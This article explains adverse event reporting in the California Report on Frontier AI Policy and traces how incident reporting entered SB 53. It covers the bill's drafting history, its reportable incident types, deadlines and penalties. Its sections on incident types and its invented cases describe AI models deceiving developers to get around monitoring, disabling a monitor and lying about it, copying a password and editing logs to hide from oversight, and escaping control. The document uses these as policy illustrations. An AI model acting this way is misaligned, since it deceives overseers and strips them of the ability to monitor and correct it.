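# Adverse event reporting in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and incident reporting under SB 53

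## What the California report recommended

In adverse event reporting, a public body collects reports of harms and other unwanted outcomes to learn what a product does once people are using it. Some reports come from firms that are required to file them, and others come voluntarily from users or professionals. Medicine and aviation regulators have used such reporting for decades. In June 2025 the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by scholars whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, recommended it for artificial intelligence. Three months later the state enacted SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

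### The veto and the working group

The recommendation originated in Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, which concerned the safety of large AI models, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state, among other things. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, whether or not the setting was risky. He agreed in his veto message, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

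On the same day, Newsom named three people who would help with that analysis: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Li had already vocally opposed SB 1047, and her AI startup had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). In a statement from California Senate District 11, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the veto a missed opportunity but said he looked forward to engaging with the group.

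In the *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024), the three co-leads said they would publish a draft report in early 2025, take comments, and publish a final version by summer. They released the draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, mostly from academia, industry and civil society. In the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, dated 17 June, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) state that they do not argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation". They offer principles that officials could consider when drafting laws, and include a chapter on adverse event reporting.

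### Why wait for harm to be reported?

Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless measures, but waiting for better evidence may leave them too late to act. The working group therefore favours policies that produce evidence, including adverse event reporting, public disclosure, outside testing and whistleblower protection. Reporting covers what happens after release. Even well-designed safety policies will not prevent every serious bad outcome, so somebody has to find out about those that occur.

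Three contributors to the report, Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, pressed this point two weeks later in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025). Tests before release cannot anticipate how a general-purpose model will behave in every setting where people use it, and private companies hold most of the information about what it does there. CalMatters (2025) noted that the draft report cites a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies also called for a reporting system. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter and had also endorsed SB 1047, told CalMatters that the draft "seems like progress to me".

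Bommasani and colleagues define adverse event reporting as "a proactive monitoring system designed to collect information about relevant events or incidents" from both mandatory and voluntary reporters. "Proactive" overstates it, because the agency waits for reports to come in and can be proactive only in what it does with them afterwards. Later in the chapter, Bommasani and colleagues attribute the low cost of such systems to their "passive nature". *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a longer 2025 paper on the same proposal by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, also calls them passive monitoring.

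The working group took existing reporting systems in vaccine safety, aviation and cybersecurity as models for adverse event reporting. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run together, collects reports of possible reactions after vaccination. These reports give analysts possible problems to investigate, but do not establish that a vaccine caused a reaction. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports of safety incidents. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots can admit mistakes without writing directly to the agency that can suspend their licences. In cybersecurity, a 2022 statute directs the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.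 CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule, contains the detailed terms.

The three differ a good deal in how they treat the people who report, as a comparison drawn mostly from Gailmard and colleagues makes plain:

| System | Duty to report | Protection for those who report | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAERS (vaccines) | Voluntary, with some mandates for providers under emergency use | Shield from civil liability for manufacturers and providers | Yes |
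| ASRS (aviation) | Voluntary | Shield from civil liability, and immunity from enforcement, including licence suspensions | Anonymized reports only |
| CISA (cyber incidents) | Voluntary, with mandatory reports to follow | Liability protection for filing a report | Limited |

The idea of applying adverse event reporting to AI predates the California report. According to the document list of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (2025), that federal panel recommended in November 2023 that government "Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting". Bommasani and colleagues base their list of benefits on that recommendation and disclose in a footnote that some of them also wrote it. The committee's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists Ho, a senior advisor on the California report, as a member. The federal recommendation, the California chapter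 and the two Stanford papers are therefore not four independent endorsements, because an overlapping group of people developed the same proposal across them.

### The choices a designer has to make

According to the working group, the designers of a reporting system must decide four things. The first is which realized harms, or other unintended and detrimental outcomes, trigger a report. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are a hard case. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects them, and the working group mentions them among the things that monitoring reveals in other fields, but it does not say whether a reporting system for AI should include them.

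Next, the designer decides what information a report must contain and in what format. This includes how to handle confidentiality, since people report more freely when their names are withheld. The designer then decides who must report and who may do so voluntarily. Reporting is usually mandatory for businesses and voluntary for the public, and the more people may report, the more unreliable reports an agency has to read. Finally, the designer decides who receives the information. Individual reports or summaries can go to enforcement agencies, agencies without enforcement powers, other companies in the supply chain, or everyone.

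Gailmard and colleagues add to the list a deadline for reporting and the penalties and protections that induce people to comply. The California report's chapter includes some material on protections but none on deadlines. That is a gap for a law, because people can easily put off reporting without a deadline.

Who must report also depends on the California report's chapter on thresholds. In that chapter, the working group cautions against selecting developers by customary measures of company size, such as headcount, because small firms can build influential models and a very large firm may do little work on AI. It accepts training compute as a first filter, but not as the only test.

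The working group expects four benefits from a system designed along these lines. Regulators would hear about harms that nobody had thought to list in advance. Developers who learned of a widespread fault could fix it before it led to an expensive failure. A common format would help government and industry spot patterns and pass on warnings. The system would also cost little compared with other forms of regulation, since a firm bears a cost only when something has gone wrong.

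The evidence for adverse event reporting is uneven. Bommasani and colleagues say there is evidence that reporting prevents costly incidents and recalls, but cite none. Gailmard and colleagues cite a CISA pilot that warned more than 7,600 organizations of weaknesses in their systems and led to over 3 million fixes. This is a good result, but it only indirectly supports requiring firms to report their own accidents, because the pilot was a warning service. Gailmard and colleagues also concede that in any reporting system, a count of incidents means little unless one knows how often people used the model, since fifty bad outcomes could come from a thousand uses or a billion. Bommasani and colleagues treat reporting as a complement to controlled trials and large studies.

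### Three difficulties

The working group identifies three difficulties with adverse event reporting: defining the reportable event, the agency's capacity, and people's reluctance to report. The group puts the definition first, but it comes last here because it is the hardest to resolve under the group's own principles.

The working group warns that someone has to read and investigate the reports every year. It cites the federal cyber rule, and estimates that administering it and reviewing the reports will cost CISA "in the billions of dollars" over ten years. But CISA itself estimated a total of $2.6 billion over eleven years, $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. It expected the rule to cover 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports, which is roughly $5,700 of federal money per report. California would have far fewer frontier developers to deal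 with, so the total cost should be much lower, though a single AI incident might well take more expertise to investigate than a typical network intrusion.

The working group responds to the cost problem by arguing that the benefits "likely far exceed" the costs, given how much cyber incidents cost. This argument is not very strong, because CISA's summary of its rule doesn't put a dollar figure on the benefits it describes. The working group also argues, more practically, that clear criteria and a fixed set of information in each report save investigators work. Several commenters on the draft had the more basic worry that California's government lacked the technical expertise to regulate AI at all.

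Underreporting is the third difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues write that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, and give adverse vaccine reactions as the example. Their source is a review of reporting systems for adverse drug events, not vaccine reactions, but evidence on drug reactions still supports the general point. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a systematic review in which as many as 94% of drug reactions went unreported. It also cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. The 94% figure comes from spontaneous reporting, in which clinicians report on their own initiative, so it doesn't show how many people would ignore a legal duty to report.

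A frontier developer has reasons to stay silent that a busy doctor may not have. Gailmard and colleagues list legal liability, closer scrutiny from regulators, reputational damage and losing ground to competitors. The working group concludes that reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, or where the law offers something in return, such as a safe harbor (a promise not to punish a firm for what it honestly reports). The standard example is the immunity that ASRS gives pilots, and the working group added a mention of immunity to the report after the draft. The working group also notes that a company can only report events it has the means to detect.

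### Sharing reports and using existing powers

The chapter ends with four principles for a government-run system, two of which concern how reports are handled after they arrive. The working group recommends that reports reach the agencies with expertise and authority in the relevant field. Developers may know a model well but know little about hospitals or banks, while an agency that oversees hospitals may never hear that a model has failed in one. Gailmard and colleagues suggest that a central office receive reports and distribute them securely, sending those about medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration and those about aircraft to ASRS. The working group would let the government keep reports confidential to protect trade secrets. It would also consider letting agencies share anonymized findings with other developers who could benefit, much as security researchers warn a software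 maker about a flaw before publishing it.

The California report also recommends that government use the powers it already has. This builds on Newsom's 2023 order that state agencies review their existing authority in light of AI. If an adverse event report reveals a defective product or a deceptive service, consumer and product-safety law may already cover it, so agencies need not wait for an AI statute that may be out of date by the time it passes. If no existing power applies, legislators will have learned of a gap they can fill. This is sensible, but the agencies that Gailmard and colleagues name as already holding recall and enforcement powers are all federal: the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. California could send them reports but could not tell them how to respond.

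### Mandatory and voluntary reports together

Another principle is to require developers to report adverse events and allow everyone else to do so. Developers understand how their models work and fail, but they see only part of what happens once other firms build products on those models and the public uses them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, makes the same case and adds reports from citizens. The Food and Drug Administration already requires manufacturers of medical devices to report and allows patients to report voluntarily.

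The working group's example of a hybrid system is CISA, whose web portal takes both mandatory and voluntary reports, but this overstates how much mandatory reporting was in place. When the California report came out, federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA, but the requirement for private operators of critical infrastructure was still a proposed rule. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* describes town halls at which CISA took more input on the rule's scope and burden. The medical-device programme is the better precedent because its mandatory and voluntary parts both exist.

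The working group also suggests that developers could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing a model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary of the results. This is meant to reward testing. But the argument for adverse event reporting was that testing before release misses problems, so a regulator would especially want to know when a well-tested model fails in use. A different reward, such as a shorter reporting form, would make more sense.

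### Narrow criteria, then wider ones

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy makes two recommendations for defining a reportable event that are in tension. In its list of difficulties, it asks for criteria "broad enough to encompass unforeseen or emergent sources of risk", because nobody fully knows what frontier models can do. In its principles, it recommends starting with "a tightly defined set of harms", because systems elsewhere with overly inclusive criteria have sometimes collected so many trivial reports that the serious ones were hard to find. But the first benefit the report lists is that regulators would learn of harms without having to specify them beforehand, and it is unclear how a short list of specified harms would make that possible.

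The California report relies mainly on revising the reporting criteria over time. The agency would begin with a few clearly defined harms, so that reports are complete and comparable. It would then regularly review the reports in aggregate for new kinds of risk and change the criteria to match. The working group suggests that legislators might give the agency the authority to do so. As a precedent for revision, it cites California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover new kinds of information, although legislation is slower than an agency's own rulemaking. Gailmard and colleagues add the example of the Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel Initiative, which started with narrow criteria and expanded as its infrastructure matured. On the closely related problem of keeping the list of models a policy covers up to date, *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*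 (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) recommends scheduling periodic reviews and designating a capable body to make the updates, with the information and expertise it needs.

Revision has its own weakness, because an agency that receives reports of only three kinds of harm will learn little about a fourth. Voluntary reports can partly make up for this, a point Gailmard and colleagues make more directly than the California chapter does. They would require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and rely on voluntary reports for the rest. The working group also expects agencies to look for gaps themselves.

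The chapter contains another possible solution, though the working group does not present it as one. Criteria can define the outcome narrowly but leave the cause open, as in the chapter's example of an event that causes material harm to life, physical property or financial interests. Such a rule is short and fairly clear, and it covers a death that a model contributed to in a way nobody had foreseen. However, it applies only after harm has occurred, so it would exclude near misses and dangerous capabilities that had not yet hurt anyone.

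Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that a narrow list of severe events could divert scarce resources from familiar harms, such as bias, to speculative ones. They accept this drawback so that an agency gets reports it can use.

The chapter in the March draft did not define its central terms, and several commenters asked what counted as an adverse event, an incident or a harm, and how the process would work in detail. Others raised the costs to companies and the practical difficulties of a statewide database, or proposed working with existing reporting efforts. In response, the working group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow scope, so that important reports would not be lost among too many others, and added a warning about the fatigue of having to report the same thing to several places. The final report still does not define the terms. It recommends a tightly defined set of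 harms but does not list them, so legislators who wanted to follow the advice had to write the list themselves.

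## How incident reporting entered SB 53

### The precursor in SB 1047

Senator Wiener already had a list of reportable events from SB 1047. The final text of that bill, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways:

- A model acts on its own, other than at a user's request.
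- Someone steals, leaks or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds), or the weights "escape".
- The controls on a model critically fail.
- Someone uses a model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

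SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. A company therefore could not have delayed its report until it was certain. The bill defined incidents by increased risk, so it also covered near misses. A company whose model weights had been stolen might have had to report the theft even if the thief had not yet used them. The bill gave the public no way to report incidents. Its official summary mentions only the developers' duty and protections for employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

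### The July amendments

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. It revived two other parts of SB 1047: protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That was three weeks before the California report came out and six weeks before Wiener added incident reporting, so the vote does not show how senators viewed the reporting duty.

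Senator Scott Wiener added incident reporting to SB 53 on 8 July. His press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said that the new provisions "draw on the recommendations" of the working group's report. It also described the bill as "a work in progress".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the new text. Large developers had to report a "critical safety incident" to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering it. There were four kinds:

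- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialized
- loss of control of a model that caused death, injury or financial damage
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this

A catastrophic risk was a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold applied only to the second kind of incident, so a company had to report stolen weights whether or not anyone was harmed.

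Members of the public could now report incidents too, but the Attorney General had to review only developers' reports. The 15-day deadline was five times as long as SB 1047's, and the committee's analysis does not explain why Wiener lengthened it.

The committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, questioned the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents to the Attorney General. It noted that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, allowed 72 hours. It also doubted that the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an emergency. Wiener agreed to a two-step system. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee gave the example of a company discovering that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon. The report to the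 Attorney General would still be due within 15 days.

Another amendment required the Attorney General to publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year, starting in 2027. The committee reasoned that if only the Attorney General saw the reports, other decision-makers could overlook serious risks. It quoted the California report on the information gap between government and industry. Individual reports would stay exempt from public records requests.

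The committee also added a fifth reportable event, which was a model first reaching one of the danger thresholds in its developer's own safety protocol. This would have warned the state before anything went wrong.

From 2030, independent auditors would check each year whether developers were following those protocols. The committee took the idea from the working group's support for third-party assessment, and delayed the start so that enough auditors could enter the field. The audits mattered for reporting because each protocol had to describe how the company would monitor for critical safety incidents, and an auditor might have noticed if a company had none to report because it was not looking for them.

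The same amendments cut the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. The analysis gives no reason for the change. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Bauer-Kahan challenged the figure of 100 at a hearing, telling Wiener, "That seems like a lot." Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said of the threshold, "We had to pick a number." The newspaper dates the cut to September, but it is already in the committee's July text.

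### The September rewrite

Wiener rewrote much of the bill on 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted. In *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said several cuts were made "to address opposition concerns". These included removing the audits and limiting some incident types to those that caused actual harm.

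Under the new text, a company had to report unauthorized access to its weights only if death or bodily injury resulted. Financial damage from a loss of control no longer had to be reported. Deception by a model had to be reported only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The new text also removed the fifth reportable event, a change missing from the committee's list of cuts.

The change on stolen weights damaged the provision most, because it made a report due only after an injury. Stealing weights does not injure anyone by itself. Any injury would come later, when someone used the stolen model, so the report would come too late to serve as a warning. The developer might also never learn that the injury was connected to the theft.

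| Text | Recipient | Deadline | Theft of weights reportable | Casualty threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024) | Attorney General | 72 hours | If it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | "Mass casualties" |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Attorney General | 15 days | Always | More than 100 |
| SB 53 with the committee's July amendments | Attorney General | 15 days, plus 24-hour notice to a suitable authority of imminent danger | Always | More than 50 |
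| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | Cal OES | Same | Only if death or injury resulted | More than 50 |

The September text was broader in one respect, because it required every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. The July amendments had limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The September text raised that threshold to $500 million for the bill's stricter duties. It also let a company amend its incident report as it learned more.

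The reports would now go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) instead of the Attorney General. Neither the committee nor the Senate's analysts recorded a reason for the change. Speed is one possible explanation, given the committee's doubts in July about the Attorney General, but according to the September analysis, Cal OES may also be less able than law enforcement to respond quickly. Another possible explanation is cost. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the bill, and said it could not absorb the expense, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. It may also have mattered that Cal OES already housed the state's cybersecurity centre.

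One possible advantage of the move to Cal OES was that companies may report more candidly to an agency that does not prosecute them, as with NASA's reporting system for pilots. But nobody is on record making that argument for Cal OES, and the bill let Cal OES pass reports to other agencies.

The bill was rewritten faster than the official papers were updated. The Senate's analysis of 12 September still reprinted statements from Wiener's office and a sponsor that companies would report to the Attorney General, and it did not estimate what the work would cost Cal OES.

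### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July, the Secure AI Project and its allies said that SB 53 followed the California report by combining "a tightly defined set of critical safety incidents" with voluntary reports from the public.

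Anthropic was the only major AI developer to support the bill publicly. Its letter, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, listed the 15-day reporting duty among requirements that "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". But the practices it then described were publishing safety policies and documentation about Anthropic's models. Neither involves reporting accidents to a government, so the letter is poor evidence that companies were already doing so.

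Other developers were less supportive. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules, the San Francisco Public Press reported, while Google took no public position.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. The Chamber of Progress objected that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and covered hypothetical scenarios. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless it was amended. In July they argued that a developer could not feasibly report incidents involving systems outside its control that other companies had built on its model. They also asked for clearer triggers for reporting and a more flexible deadline, because a company might not know all the facts within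 15 days.

The objection about other companies' systems has some merit, since the working group noted that developers see only part of what happens to their models after release. However, the deadline ran from the day the developer discovered an incident, so a company was not late in reporting one it didn't know about. The complaint about the deadline was weaker, because a report needed only the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualified, and from September a company could correct it later. The trade groups still repeated the complaint that month, and added that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

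### The charge that lobbying weakened the bill

The San Francisco Public Press reported in September that intense lobbying by AI companies had weakened SB 53, citing the change on stolen weights as a leading example. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the newspaper that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, said that theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities". She preferred New York's bill, which, like SB 1047, required reports of events that increased the risk of critical harm even if they caused none.

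Mebust said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic had provided technical assistance, and Wiener had held talks with TechNet, one of the trade groups seeking amendments. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits and why, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." For a later article, the San Francisco Public Press requested legislative records and received letters to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

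Wiener defended the bill as "very light touch" at the hearing on 11 September. He was responding to a Republican legislator who feared that it would stifle innovation, not to the charge that he had conceded too much. He also argued that a serious accident in an unregulated industry would provoke a backlash far worse for innovation than the bill.

The general charge is well supported, because the committee wrote in its analysis that the cuts were meant to satisfy opponents. It is less clear who asked for the change on stolen weights. In their July letter, the trade groups called for an end to "vague triggers", but the passages the committee reprinted include no request to exempt thefts that had not yet hurt anyone.

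### Passage

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

### How much the report contributed

Senator Scott Wiener's statements suggest that the reporting duty came from the California report. His July release said that the new provisions drew on the working group's recommendations, and by September another, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, said that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the group. But Wiener had good reason to emphasize the connection, because he needed the signature of the governor who had convened the group.

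The content of the duty comes more from SB 1047 than from the working group. SB 1047 already required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General, including compromised weights, models acting on their own and failures of control. The working group had not supplied a list of incidents or a deadline, and the committee's 24-hour rule came from a comparison with New York's bill.

The report's influence is clearer in the channel for reports from the public and the annual summary, both of which SB 1047 lacked. The channel matches the working group's advice to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the bill "strongly incorporates" this recommendation. The committee also quoted the report to justify the annual summary.

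The timing also suggests that the report influenced the bill. Wiener had revived other parts of SB 1047 in SB 53 but did not add incident reporting until three weeks after the working group endorsed the idea. He might have added it anyway, especially with New York's bill advancing. Most likely, the report made it politically possible to bring back a requirement Wiener had already written for SB 1047, because the governor's own experts now recommended something like it.

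## What SB 53 requires and how it differs from the recommendation

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The final list of reportable events is short. In the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the enacted text, a critical safety incident is any of four events involving a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations:

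- Someone accesses, modifies or steals the model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

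SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by evading the control of its developer or user; or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is publicly available elsewhere.

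These conditions leave out some very large harms. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition at any scale. If a model contributed to hundreds of deaths at different times and through separate channels, those deaths might not count either, because they would not arise from a single incident.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control" or make clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". The simplest reading is that the casualties or damage must exceed the threshold, but a lawyer could argue that an attack that killed ten people but might have killed hundreds also qualifies. Theft of model weights or loss of control qualifies if it results in injury to even one person.

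Deception is the only one of the four incident types that a developer must report before anyone is harmed, a point *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) also makes. Whether SB 53 gives the state any early warning therefore depends largely on how developers interpret the deception clause.

### Three invented cases

SB 53 could protect an employee who reports a theft of model weights that the developer has no duty to report. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, for example, the developer would have no duty to report the theft if nobody had been hurt. But SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the Attorney General of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. For this purpose, it defines those incidents more broadly, to include thefts of weights that lead only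 to property damage. LawAI criticizes this arrangement for placing the responsibility to disclose catastrophic risks on a loosely defined group of employees instead of on companies.

Next, suppose that researchers build a test in which a model can finish its task only by switching off a monitoring program. The model switches it off and then lies about having done so. The developer would not have to report this, because the researchers designed the test to elicit deception. Without this exclusion, developers might avoid running such tests. But the exclusion is fairly narrow, and it would not apply if the model had deceived its developer during a test of its programming skill.

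Finally, suppose that a developer's engineers use an unreleased model to maintain the company's own software. Without being told to, the model copies a password and edits the logs to hide this from the monitoring system. SB 53 covers internal use, so the incident can count even though the public has no access to the model. The model has also deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, outside any test. The incident is therefore reportable if the model's conduct demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It probably does not if the model was only hiding a failed task. The case for reporting is much stronger if the model was using the password to remove restrictions on itself, because SB 53 lists evading the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could occur. SB 53 gives no measure of "materially" and no baseline for "increased", and the developer, which may prefer not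 to report, decides first.

### Filing a report

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. A firm that is still investigating can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident, and SB 53 imposes no general duty to look for incidents. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to incidents, but smaller ones do not need a framework. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models less powerful than frontier models.

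The deadline is shorter when a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone: the developer then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Except in cases of deception, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody has already suffered harm. In the Assembly committee's example of a model that had helped someone develop a bioweapon, the company would seem to have no duty to report until the weapon hurt someone.

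A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. The form is easy to complete, but it does not require the name of the model, the cause of the incident or what the developer has done about it, which an investigator would want to know. SB 53 doesn't expressly authorize Cal OES to demand more information.

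Cal OES has set up a secure online portal through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal and states that developers and members of the public can use it to submit reports confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review those from the public.

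### After a report arrives

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The Legislature's stated reason was that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security.

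From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's register entry for these reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the same date as the first deadline and lists no reports filed so far. Anonymizing the information may be difficult because the law covers so few companies. If Cal OES reviewed only one or two incidents in a year, it might have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying the developer.

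The state might also stop receiving some reports directly. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as compliant with SB 53 for as long as it does so. Breaking the federal standard would violate SB 53. But the federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so Cal OES might not learn of an incident that a company had properly reported to the federal government. In that case, its annual report would be incomplete.

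### Penalties

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents. A large frontier developer that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller developers, even if they fail to report a fatal loss of control.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies are in which group, because developers do not always disclose how much computing power they use. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. If that was right, xAI had to report incidents but faced no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

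Employees provide a partial check on companies that fail to report incidents. California law protects any employee who tells a government agency about such a failure, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers too small to deter a company of this size, but the employee can also sue.

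### Summaries of risk from internal use

The Cal OES portal also accepts summaries of any assessments that large frontier developers make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must send Cal OES these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing.

An incident report describes something that has happened, while a summary describes what a company thinks could happen. Both can cover the same subject. A developer need not report the deception in the second invented case as an incident, but the result might appear in a summary if the developer used it to assess internal risk.

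Like incident reports, the summaries are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES must also restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The provisions on sharing with other officials and on the annual report mention incidents but not these summaries.

### The law beside the recommendation

The table compares SB 53 with the four design choices and four principles that Bommasani and colleagues set out in the California report.

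| | California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice:** reportable events | Realized harms or other detrimental outcomes | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm |
| **Choice:** information reported | Specified content and format, confidential where useful | Four items, exempt from public records requests |
| **Choice:** who reports | Typically, businesses must and the public may | Every frontier developer must and the public may |
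| **Choice:** who receives the information | Government, industry or the public | Cal OES, which may pass reports to other officials |
| **Principle:** share reports with expert agencies | Recommended, with anonymized findings for other developers a possibility | Sharing with agencies optional; no provision for other developers |
| **Principle:** start narrow, then revise | Periodic review of the reporting criteria | Narrow start, no required review of the criteria |
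| **Principle:** combine mandatory and voluntary reports | Recommended | Adopted, but Cal OES may ignore reports from the public |
| **Principle:** use existing regulatory powers | Recommended | Other laws stay in force, but no agency has to act on a report |

SB 53 follows the California report's design choices fairly closely and adds the deadlines and penalties that the report's chapter on reporting lacked. It also improves on the recommendation by leaving out the exemption for developers that test a model thoroughly before release.

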